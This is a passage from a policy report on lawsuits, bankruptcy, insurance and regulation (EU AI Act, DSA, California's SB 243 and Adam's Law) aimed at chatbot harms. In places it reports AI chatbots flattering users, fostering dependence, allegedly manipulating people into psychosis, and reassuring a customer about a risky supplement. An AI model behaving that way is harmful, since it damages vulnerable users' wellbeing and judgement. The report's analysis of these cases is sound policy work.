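Garcia's claim for her own emotional distress failed because the company's alleged conduct was aimed at her son, she was not present, and Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact. If grieving parents can't bring this kind of claim, people with weaker ties to the user are unlikely to succeed with one.

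Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Conway ruled that supplying technology similar to Character.AI's would not make Google liable. But Garcia had also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and specialised computing that the app could not exist without. If true, that could make Google liable as the maker of a defective component, or for knowingly helping Character.AI do harm. The ruling came close to adopting a comparison made by participants in the Singapore roundtable, who likened models to car brakes.

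### Free speech and Section 230

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the whole suit. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, much as the Supreme Court had let a beer seller argue on behalf of young men barred from buying beer. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. Speech expresses something, and in her view the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model do so. They had compared the app to video games and social media without explaining the relevant similarity.

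The free-speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls this analysis cursory and points out that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. Two digital rights groups also supported an immediate appeal in CDT and EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). The question Conway left open is worrying because, if a chatbot's answers had no protection at all, a state could punish a developer for answers about politics that its governor disliked. But protecting the answers would not necessarily defeat a suit like Garcia's, because much of it concerned age checks and missing controls.

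The other likely defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that a federal judge recently applied the law to a claim that Google had advertised its app store as safe even though it contained many scam apps made by other people.

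A chatbot generates its answers, so its developer looks much less like a host for other people's material. But a company could argue that an answer came partly from the user's prompt or, on Character.AI, from another user's description of the character. Garcia alleged that user-created characters still relied mainly on Character.AI's own programming and training data.

Stan (2026) writes in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have already rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. Conway's order does not support this claim because it never discusses Section 230.

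### Settlement before trial

In January 2026, Garcia settled with Character.AI, its founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and KEYT reported that the terms were not immediately available. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. Moen dates the dismissal of the settled Character.AI cases to October, so the January dismissal was probably provisional.

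A settlement spares a family years of litigation and the risk of losing. It also makes the developer pay for more of the harm, even if outsiders don't know how much more. But other developers learn little about which precautions would have been enough, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that early rulings like hers may give claimants false hope. He also raises the possibility that such suits could wipe out the AI industry.

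The families' lawsuits may have changed Character.AI's product before any of them ended. In November 2025, the company stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters. Regulators were also pressing the company, so the change can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

### When the company cannot pay

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company reorganise or sell itself under a court's supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds".

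Character.AI's operational problems would have been serious even without any lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites figures that 404 Media took from the chief executive's court declaration. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month.

Bankruptcy automatically halts most suits against a company, though usually not those against other defendants such as Google. Someone with an injury claim must file it in the bankruptcy case, where it normally ranks behind secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. A family still waiting for settlement money would usually have the same priority. The court can also take back some payments the company made in the 90 days before it filed.

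Claimants also cannot expect to sue the app's next owner for old injuries. The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) describes a sale "free and clear" of claims, to the fullest extent the law allows. In such a sale, creditors generally seek payment from the sale proceeds.

That money may not cover much. Character.AI had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports winning bids totaling a little over $52 million. A company called Smirks and Pangs would pay more than $32 million in cash and other consideration for the platform, and Disney would pay $20 million for other assets.

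This would roughly cover the debt, but the company is also still losing money and must pay its bankruptcy lawyers and bankers. In August it was losing $8–9 million a month. At that rate, it would lose another $21–24 million between the filing and 31 December, when the sales are due to be completed. The court still has to approve both sales, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December. Nobody outside the case can yet say how much, if anything, will be left for people with injury claims.

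Disney's deal is narrower than a takeover, and Disney will not run the app. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) described the deal as a perpetual, non-exclusive licence to the company's intellectual property. The auction result confirms a licence to "certain" property and adds that Disney will also acquire some of the company's own legal claims.

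The bankruptcy shows the limits of suing a firm that cannot pay, but the firm had once been worth far more. In August 2024 it announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google licensed its model and rehired its founders. Garcia sued two months later and alleged that the deal had left behind "a shell of a company". If she was right, most of the company's value was out of its victims' reach before the first of them sued.

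Conway's ruling on component makers is especially valuable to later claimants because Google can still pay damages. A family harmed by a small companion app with no rich partner would have no such company to sue. It would face in full the problem Shavell describes, where a defendant lacks the assets to pay for the harm it caused.

State governments can sometimes get something other than money. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that two days after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, a coalition of attorneys general told the court that any sale must deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues". They reserved the right to object. Under the terms announced in December, the new owner will not receive the accounts of users under 18, though it is unclear whether the states caused this.

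### The suits against OpenAI

OpenAI is a much richer defendant, so the cases against it are a better test of what lawsuits can do. Stan counted more than 20 pending in June 2026. A court in San Francisco is handling many of them together as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*.

In October, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more lawsuits. One alleges that months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT led to the suicide of a 15-year-old with no history of mental health problems. In the other two, users say that ChatGPT manipulated them for months and left them with psychosis. The group represents the claimants, and no court has tested these allegations. The complaints concern the design of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had to roll back for sycophancy. OpenAI's published account of that failure could therefore become evidence about what the company knew and when.

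Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on 1 June. Its 83-page complaint alleges that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide, and it seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable. Moen records further state suits on 14 October. A state can sue even when no victim can afford a lawyer, which removes one of the main obstacles to recovering damages. It can also seek penalties and changes to the product. But attorneys general are mostly elected, and they may prefer cases that voters have heard of.

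The strength of OpenAI's defences varies from case to case. One woman is suing over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which she alleges ChatGPT encouraged. The company replies that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The argument that it could not have known is strong if his messages looked like ordinary questions but weak if he described his plan, so the court will need to see the conversations.

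In the suit the 16-year-old's parents filed in August 2025, OpenAI relies more on the user's own conduct. In its November 2025 response, the company said that he had broken its terms of use, that he had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. His parents allege that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm.

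The argument about his earlier risk bears on causation, and a jury may take it seriously. The 100 referrals could help either side. They show that OpenAI had built a safeguard that worked many times, but they also suggest that the system detected the danger and the conversations continued anyway. The breach of the terms of use seems the weakest of the three arguments, because a company that expects teenagers to use its product can also expect some of them to ignore the terms.

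### Europe's new rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will soon help European claimants with some of these problems. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not carelessness.

The claimant's case also becomes easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if it refuses. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume a defect, causation or both, as long as the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise. This would help a user who can show that a chatbot probably harmed her but can't explain how the model works.

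The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of private data. Much of the harm from generative AI falls outside that list:

| Harm | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A chatbot's defect causes a diagnosed depression | Yes |
| A user becomes lonelier or more dependent, with no diagnosis | No |
| A cloned voice tricks a firm into sending money | No, since this is purely financial loss and the victim is a company |
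| A stranger appears in a fake nude | Only if it causes a recognised injury and she can show that the generator was defective |
| An AI system discriminates against a job applicant | No, not for the discrimination itself |
| Readers lose trust in the news | No |

These rules exempt free and open-source software if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. Victims therefore can't use them to sue the developers of some of the image models used to make fake nudes.

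Another gap could affect ordinary chatbots. Under the directive's introductory text, information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's highest court ruled against a newspaper reader who had followed a printed health tip to leave grated horseradish on her skin for hours instead of minutes. The court held that wrong advice alone did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer might argue that the same reasoning applies to a chatbot's bad advice. The claimant could answer, much as Garcia did in Florida, that the fault lies in the software that generated the advice, but courts have yet to settle the point.

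In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people sue for a wider range of harm, including discrimination. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could then have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's output. Courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect an agreement.

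The withdrawal matters little to someone with a physical injury, who can use the product directive. It matters much more to the job applicant, who must rely on national negligence rules, discrimination law and data protection law, and must prove what happened inside a system she has never seen.

### When insurance reduces the risk

Insurance can help when a company can't pay for the harm it causes, but it can also make the company less careful. In the earlier example, care at level x costs 50x² million dollars and the expected harm is 100(1−x) million. Suppose lawsuits make the developer pay for half of that harm. Without insurance, it chooses x = 0.5. With a policy that covers everything for a fixed premium, it chooses x = 0, since more care would save it nothing. If the policy covers only 80%, it chooses x = 0.1. The choice returns to 0.5 only if the insurer can observe the developer's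 care and cut the premium to match.

Insurers reduce risk when they can check what a company does and know which precautions work. They have long experience of this with warehouse sprinklers but far less with AI, and one faulty model could produce claims from thousands of their customers at once. Some insurers at Lloyd's of London have begun to cover businesses against the risk that their AI tools will perform worse than they did when the insurer's partner tested them. This coverage rewards accuracy, which is fairly easy to test, but does much less to prevent users from becoming dependent on AI.

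Other insurers are withdrawing coverage for AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors' liability and professional mistakes.

An insurance exclusion gives a reason to be careful to a rich developer, which then has to bear its own losses. It gives no such reason to a start-up with few assets, whose victims lose the only money that might have paid them. Compulsory insurance deals with this problem for cars by requiring drivers to be able to pay for the harm they cause before they may drive. A similar rule for companion apps would make the companies behind them pay for some of the risk in advance, if insurers were willing to sell the cover and could price it.

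### Which harms lawsuits reach

Social media cases give some idea of what to expect, since they began earlier and involve similar injuries. A Los Angeles judge upheld a verdict against Meta and Google for harming a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta then settled the next Los Angeles test case during jury selection (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*).

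A California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims that four school districts had brought over children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. The districts alleged harm across a whole population of children but could not get those claims to trial, whereas a single young woman with a serious injury could win damages.

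Suits over generative AI seem likely to follow much the same pattern. They work best for deaths and serious injuries among users, where there is a named victim, a chat log and a company that can pay. Even in these cases, suits have so far led to settlements and product changes, but no judgment against a developer. Few people would ever sue over mild dependence or flattery, so lawsuits are a poor remedy for those harms.

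Florida lets bystanders sue over defective products if their injuries were foreseeable, so people can bring a claim over a chatbot they never used. But a victim of fraud or a sexual deepfake who manages to identify the tool used to harm them must still persuade a court that its maker should be liable for someone else's crime.

Class actions, in which many people sue together, can make small claims worth bringing. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, over books it had downloaded from pirate sites. Copyright law sets a range of damages for each work, so the authors did not have to prove how much each had lost. The downloaded files also showed whose books the company had taken. By contrast, people who trust the news a little less because of AI have no fixed sum to claim and no record showing that they were affected.

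## Rules set and enforced by regulators

A regulator can act for people whose losses are too small or too scattered for a lawsuit, and it can act before anyone gets hurt. Suppose the law says that a chatbot must end a child's session after one hour. The company then knows what to build, and the regulator needs to check that it has done so, using documents the company must file, parents' complaints, or accounts that officials open as 15-year-olds. If sessions run past the hour, the regulator can seek a penalty and an order to correct the product without proving that the extra time made a particular child ill.

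To deter violations, the expected penalty has to exceed the profit from breaking the rule. California's newest chatbot law allows penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If ignoring the rule earned a company an extra $120 a year from each child, doing so would be profitable only if the yearly chance of getting caught were below 2.4% at the $5,000 maximum, or below 0.8% at the $15,000 maximum. A regulator that catches few offenders can therefore still deter the rest, as long as courts award close to the maximum and the company has the money to pay.

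Several governments now have rules for chatbots, or are working on them:

| Rule | What it demands | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, manipulation bans | No AI that distorts people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm | In force since February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, largest models | Assess and reduce systemic risks | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
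| EU Digital Services Act | Assess and reduce the risks of very large online services | Covers ChatGPT's search function, with duties due by January 2027 |
| California, SB 243 | Disclose that the chatbot is AI, and have a plan for suicidal users | In force since January 2026 |
| California, Adam's Law | Time limits and other safeguards for children | Signed in September 2026, with most duties starting in July 2027 |
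| US federal duty of care | Reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm | Proposed |
| China, humanlike chatbots | Measures against dependence, among others | In force since July 2026 |
| Britain, Online Safety Act | Protect users from illegal content | Government promised in February 2026 to extend it to all chatbots |
| Australia, industry codes | Keep sexual and self-harm material from children | In force for companion chatbots since March 2026 |

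### The AI Act's bans and risk duties

The AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. For the ban to apply, the technique must appreciably weaken a person's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Another ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation, even without deceiving them. Regulators don't have to prove that the company meant to distort anyone's behaviour. The maximum fine is the same as under the nudification ban.

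The bans protect adults as well as children, but they require significant harm, which excludes many cases. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, chatbots that sought a relationship made people more attached but did not worsen their emotional or social health on average, so a regulator would struggle to call the effect significant harm. The sales chatbot that reassured a customer on blood thinners about a risky supplement fits the requirement much better.

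The Act presumes that the largest models, those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, pose a systemic risk. Their developers must test them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Developers that fail to do so can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act does not list the risks a developer has to assess. Much of that detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can use to show they comply. Its safety chapter requires developers to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation. Developers must also consider what other risks their models might pose, including risks to public mental health and the environment, and decide for themselves which qualify as systemic.

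Even manipulation, a risk that developers must assess, is defined narrowly. The Code covers only manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions, which leaves out a single lonely user. Flattery that slightly distorts the judgement of millions might count, but the developer makes the first decision about that and has an interest in deciding that the risk is small.

There is a reasonable case for leaving some of this to judgement, because no agreed test exists for whether a model will weaken public trust, and a compulsory assessment might produce only paperwork. But regulators could at least require developers to publish their reasons for leaving a risk out, so that outsiders could dispute them.

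The EU amendments that introduced the nudification ban also postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, largely because the technical standards were not ready. The bans on manipulation and the duties for the largest models kept their original dates. The delay spares companies from guessing what compliance means, but job applicants who suspect discrimination have to wait another 16 months for those protections.

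### Whether ChatGPT counts as a platform

The Digital Services Act regulates online services, not AI models. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks they create and take reasonable measures to reduce them. These risks include effects on minors, mental well-being, elections and media diversity, so the Act covers much more of the user and societal layers than the Code's compulsory list. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

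On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties that come with the designation, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

The designation covers ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. It does not clearly cover ordinary conversations, which need not involve a web search, even though most people mainly know ChatGPT as something to talk to. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. But they point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging. A student who asks ChatGPT for news about an election is clearly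 using the search engine, but she may not be using it when she tells ChatGPT every night that she hates herself.

Even when the duty applies, the company writes the first assessment of its own risks. X's earlier assessments, for example, left out Grok. OpenAI's assessment will also have to cover the advertising system the company announced for Europe only weeks before the designation.

### California's rules for companion chatbots

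California regulates the product much more directly. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. The company must have a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content and to refer suicidal users to a crisis service. The company must also tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Every three hours, it must remind users it knows are minors to take a break.

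SB 243 relies on injured people to enforce it. They can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, but the statute itself sets no penalty that state officials could seek. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That figure will be hard to interpret, since a rise could mean more users are in distress or the chatbot has become better at detecting distress.

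On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law, a stricter law to protect children. It is named after Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents are suing OpenAI. The law requires companies to assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially changed chatbot, and to take reasonable measures against those risks. It also sets specific limits on chatbots, and prosecutors can enforce it.

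Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain that the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 but that most of its duties start on 1 July. The law also repeals SB 243's special rules for minors, so its text seems to leave children without the three-hour reminders from January until the replacements start in July. The suicide protocol, which protects users of all ages, stays in force throughout.

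The history of Adam's Law partly supports the objection that industries capture the rules meant to control them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) reports that OpenAI and the children's group Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure on chatbots earlier that year, then dropped it after other child safety groups criticized it. Adam's Law built on their framework, and OpenAI supported the final version, while trade associations asked for changes. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) called the bill "an important step in the right direction" but opposed it unless lawmakers amended it.

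Oversight became weaker between July and September. The July version required annual audits and let victims seek punitive damages. The final law requires audits only every two years, starting by 2029, and does not mention punitive damages. But the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) also bars a chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. Neither ban appears in the committee's July summary. Companies seem to have won more concessions on oversight than on limits to what their products may do.

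OpenAI's support for the bill does not prove regulatory capture, since the company loses fewer young users to a time limit that also binds its rivals than to one it adopted alone. But OpenAI can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than a small competitor can. The American Innovators Network, a start-up group, objected that the bill imposed disproportionate costs on young companies.

Lawmakers responded to the concern about small firms by exempting any company with less than $500 million in annual revenue from the audits until 2032. That threshold is so high that Character.AI would have been exempt even at its peak, when its revenue was running at about $64 million a year. An exemption based on the number of children using a chatbot would match the risk more closely.

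The state's capacity was another constraint. In May, the Senate Committee on Appropriations warned in *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) that the attorney general would face significant one-off costs to write regulations and major annual costs to report publicly on the audits. The final law requires neither the regulations nor the reports. Penalties go to the office of the prosecutor who wins them, or to a special enforcement fund if the attorney general wins them. This helps pay for enforcement, but it could also lead prosecutors to pursue rich companies rather than small, dangerous ones.

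### A dependent teenager in California and Europe

If a 15-year-old in California spends four hours every evening with a chatbot that plays her boyfriend, the company first has to know how old she is. A separate state law requires phones and computers to collect a user's age at account setup and send apps the user's age bracket. If the girl uses a web browser instead, the company needs another method. Eichen and Leong report that the attorney general's proposed rules would allow facial analysis, identity documents or a cryptographic proof of age, but not a user's own word.

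From July 2027, the chatbot will have to stop playing her boyfriend. By default, it will not carry over what she said the day before or send her notifications, and it will limit her to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings, so the limits apply even if her parents do nothing. But the daily limit covers only one company's chatbots, so she could spend another two hours on a competitor's.

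If she threatens suicide and the company judges the threat credible and imminent, it must notify a linked parent or offer her a direct connection to a crisis line. A notification must not put her in serious danger, which matters if she is afraid of her parents.

If the company breaks these rules, a prosecutor can seek penalties without showing that the girl became ill. She can sue only if she has suffered actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. Lost sleep and fewer friends might not be enough. If her dependence is mild, the public prosecutor is therefore more useful to her than the right to sue.

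In Europe, a minor's protection depends heavily on which chatbot she uses. If she uses ChatGPT and the chat function falls within the designation, OpenAI must consider how the service affects minors' mental well-being. It might respond with a time limit, a less affectionate model or a warning, and the Commission would have to judge whether that was enough. If she uses a small companion app, the duty to assess systemic risks does not apply. The AI Act's ban on exploiting someone's age still applies, but the authorities would have to show that the app distorted her behaviour and that significant harm was likely.

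A company can quickly check whether it complies with most of California's limits. Europe's broader duties can cover tricks that California's lawmakers did not foresee, and they also protect adults. In California, the suicide protocol covers a 30-year-old with the same habit, but the limits on time and romance do not, unless the company applies the children's rules to everyone.

California regulates chatbot features because dependence itself is hard to regulate. *Mapping AI Policy* points out that enthusiastic use can look like addiction, and that companies often hold the data needed to tell them apart. Kirk and colleagues' experiment supports limits on relationship-seeking, but there is less evidence for the two-hour daily limit. In the trial by OpenAI and MIT, people using the chatbot's most engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, about a twentieth of that limit. Both studies were of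 adults. The limit may help the heaviest users, but a child could become attached to a chatbot in much less than two hours a day.

### Age checks and free speech

To protect children, a company has to find out which of its users are children, and that can mean checking everyone's age. Under Adam's Law, it can avoid age checks only by giving all its users the children's version. An adult who wants to talk to a chatbot for three hours may have to show his face or an identity document to a company that also stores his private conversations. The age bracket from a phone's operating system reveals much less, so how much privacy users lose depends largely on how often companies need the other methods.

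*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) argues that lawmakers are copying age verification and blanket bans from social media, where they did not work. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Adam's Law contains all three as well as age checks. Parental controls cannot do much unless a company knows which accounts belong to children.

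The free-speech objection applies more strongly to some parts of Adam's Law than to others. Courts have blocked election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California, as *Mapping AI Policy* notes, because they could discourage lawful speech such as parody. Adam's Law tells companies to take reasonable measures against "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". To apply that rule, a judge might have to decide how much praise is proportionate for, say, a 14-year-old's poem. If a chatbot's answers count as speech, which Judge Conway left open in Garcia's case, the rule looks vulnerable. Switching off notifications depends much less on what the chatbot says. Time limits are in between, since they also limit what a child can read. The rest of the law can survive if a court strikes down one provision.

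Other countries make different trade-offs. Under China's December 2025 draft rules, providers could not make replacing human contact a design goal and had to remind users to pause after two hours. They were also expected to recognise users' emotions and signs of dependence, which protects adults but requires close monitoring of private conversations. Australia's codes focus on keeping sexual and self-harm material from children. Industry bodies drafted the codes, and the online safety regulator could reject them if they were too weak. Companies that break them face penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

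Britain's promised extension would cover illegal content. That would help with some of the worst outputs, but an affectionate conversation that makes a teenager dependent is not usually illegal.

### Congress and the states

No American federal law specifically requires companies to test chatbots for harm to children, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026). The advocacy group wants Congress to impose a duty of care that would require companies to take precautions against foreseeable harm to minors and publish their safety test results. It argues that companies can easily withdraw voluntary promises. It also cites leaked documents, according to which Meta, the owner of Facebook, trained chatbots to message users first in order to "improve re-engagement and user retention".

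Unlike California's list of features, a duty of care can adapt to new designs without a new statute. But a company may not know what the duty requires until a court or regulator tells it. A law could combine the two approaches, with a short list of compulsory safeguards and a general duty for everything else.

In June 2026, the House of Representatives passed a package on children's online safety by 267 votes to 117. *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the package left out the duty of care that senators considered essential. A Senate committee later advanced four bills of its own on addictive design and chatbots. Several senators had called the House version "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

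The states' laws are also at stake in these negotiations. Under pre-emption, a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. President Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI, but they were increasingly doing so six months later, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported. A president cannot cancel state laws by himself, so his administration has turned to Congress for help:

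| Date in 2026 | Proposal |
|---|---|
| 4 June | A draft from a Republican and a Democrat in the House would override state AI laws for three years |
| 10 June | The White House is negotiating to block state AI laws in return for federal online safety laws and age verification |
| 14 September | A Senate draft would override state AI laws, create a duty of care and let Washington block unsafe models |

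Lawmakers have proposed a framework that would preempt state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The White House has offered a deal that includes preemption of state AI laws, to which free-speech groups objected (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*). A Senate bill would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*), and California's laws remain in force.

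Ambrose counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns of a patchwork that would complicate compliance without protecting children much. A start-up with five employees cannot easily follow 50 different statutes, which is a reasonable argument for one national rule. But the patchwork may be less of a burden than the number of bills suggests. Colorado also passed a chatbot law in 2026 that requires companies to estimate users' ages, and Eichen and Leong expect largely the same techniques to satisfy both states' laws.

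The order in which Congress acts matters more than whether the final rules are state or federal. If Congress creates a strong duty of care at the same time as it overrides state laws, children in states without chatbot laws will gain protection. But if it overrides state laws first and leaves the duty for later, teenagers in California could lose the limits on their chatbots before any federal protection replaces them.

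### What regulators have enforced

The enforcement record is short, and much of it concerns privacy or age checks:

| Date | Regulator | Action |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Italy's data protection authority | Ordered the maker of Replika to stop using Italians' personal data |
| April 2025 | The same authority | Fined the company €5 million |
| September 2025 | US Federal Trade Commission | Ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions |
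| October 2025 | Australia's eSafety Commissioner | Sent legal notices to four companion-chatbot companies asking how they protect children |
| November 2025 | Britain's Ofcom | Fined the operator of a nudification site £50,000 for lacking age checks |
| December 2025 | European Commission | Fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act |
| June 2026 | A coalition of American states | Demanded documents from OpenAI by subpoena |

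The Replika case comes closest to the teenager's problem. The Italian authority was concerned that the app had no real way to keep children out and that its replies could be unsuitable for them. The company reacted quickly to the order, but the authority took more than two years to impose the fine. By then the company had introduced age checks, which the authority found were still flawed.

That case also suggests that regulators can apply existing laws to new products. Italy did not need a statute on companion chatbots because European data protection law already applied to an app that collected intimate details about its users. But data protection law cannot easily deal with a chatbot that makes its users dependent while handling their data lawfully.

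The fine against X shows how much easier it is to enforce a specific duty than a broad one. The Commission opened the case in December 2023 and took almost two years to reach its first decision, which covered misleading verification badges, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers' access to data. The decision did not settle the Commission's concerns about how X assessed and reduced its risks. Whether a risk assessment is bad is more open to argument than whether an archive is missing.

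The information orders and the subpoena are not findings that anyone broke the law. Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) treats the subpoena to OpenAI as an example of the powers states could lose if Congress overrides them. Even without a penalty, such demands can help regulators learn what a company knew about its users, which is often the hardest information to get from outside. Regulators then need staff who can read the answers and follow up on them.

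Companies can change a product faster than regulators can finish a case. OpenAI released its sycophantic update and withdrew it within days, and most investigations would barely have started by then. Rules that require testing before release are better suited to such failures. An investigation can still help with harm that builds up over months, especially if the regulator can order temporary changes while it works.

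### Catastrophes and everyday harm

American states have also made rules for the most dangerous AI models. *Mapping AI Policy* describes California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as the start of an unofficial national standard for catastrophic risks. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

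These laws mostly let the developer decide how to make its model safe, then require it to publish its plan and follow it. Adam's Law instead specifies what a company's product must do. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, whereas a negligent violation of Adam's Law that affected 1,000 children could bring a penalty of up to $5 million. In theory, a company could therefore pay more under Adam's Law for leaving notifications on than under SB 53 for failing to report a critical safety incident.

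The difference in method makes some sense. Few people outside the leading companies know how to stop a model from helping with a biological weapon, so lawmakers who wrote detailed instructions might get them wrong, whereas a one-hour limit is easy to understand. Regulators can also adjust rules on everyday harm after seeing how well they work. If children are no less dependent a year after the time limit starts, California can change it. If a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe fails, thousands of people could die before regulators can fix it.

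The difference in penalties is harder to defend. SB 53's $1 million fine is very little to the companies the law covers. A developer that caused a disaster would face far larger costs, but the reporting duty exists to prevent the disaster.

Neither kind of law suits harm that builds slowly across society. SB 53 applies to single incidents, and Adam's Law depends on the number of children affected. The Digital Services Act comes closest because it covers effects on elections and the media. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI's risk assessment should cover how ChatGPT chooses its sources and whether publishers lose readers as a result. The Commission could require OpenAI to measure that loss, but it would still have to decide how many readers a newspaper must lose to a chatbot before OpenAI has to act.

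## Audits and outside evaluation

OpenAI will write its own assessment of ChatGPT's risks under the Digital Services Act, so an auditor has to check what it leaves out. But an audit protects people only if the auditor is independent enough to report bad news, the standard defines what counts as a failure, the auditor has enough access to find one, somebody reads the result, and failing has consequences.

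In July 2023, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing Local Law 144, which bars employers from using certain automated tools to score or rank job applicants unless an independent auditor has checked the tools for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls the law the most developed audit mandate, and researchers have studied it closely, though it does not cover companion chatbots or deepfakes.

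### How an audit can fail

Under the New York law, the employer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor cannot have a financial stake in the employer, but still has a reason to please it, because a harsh report could cost the auditor next year's fee.

The standard measure is the impact ratio. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.8, their selection rate divided by the men's. American regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

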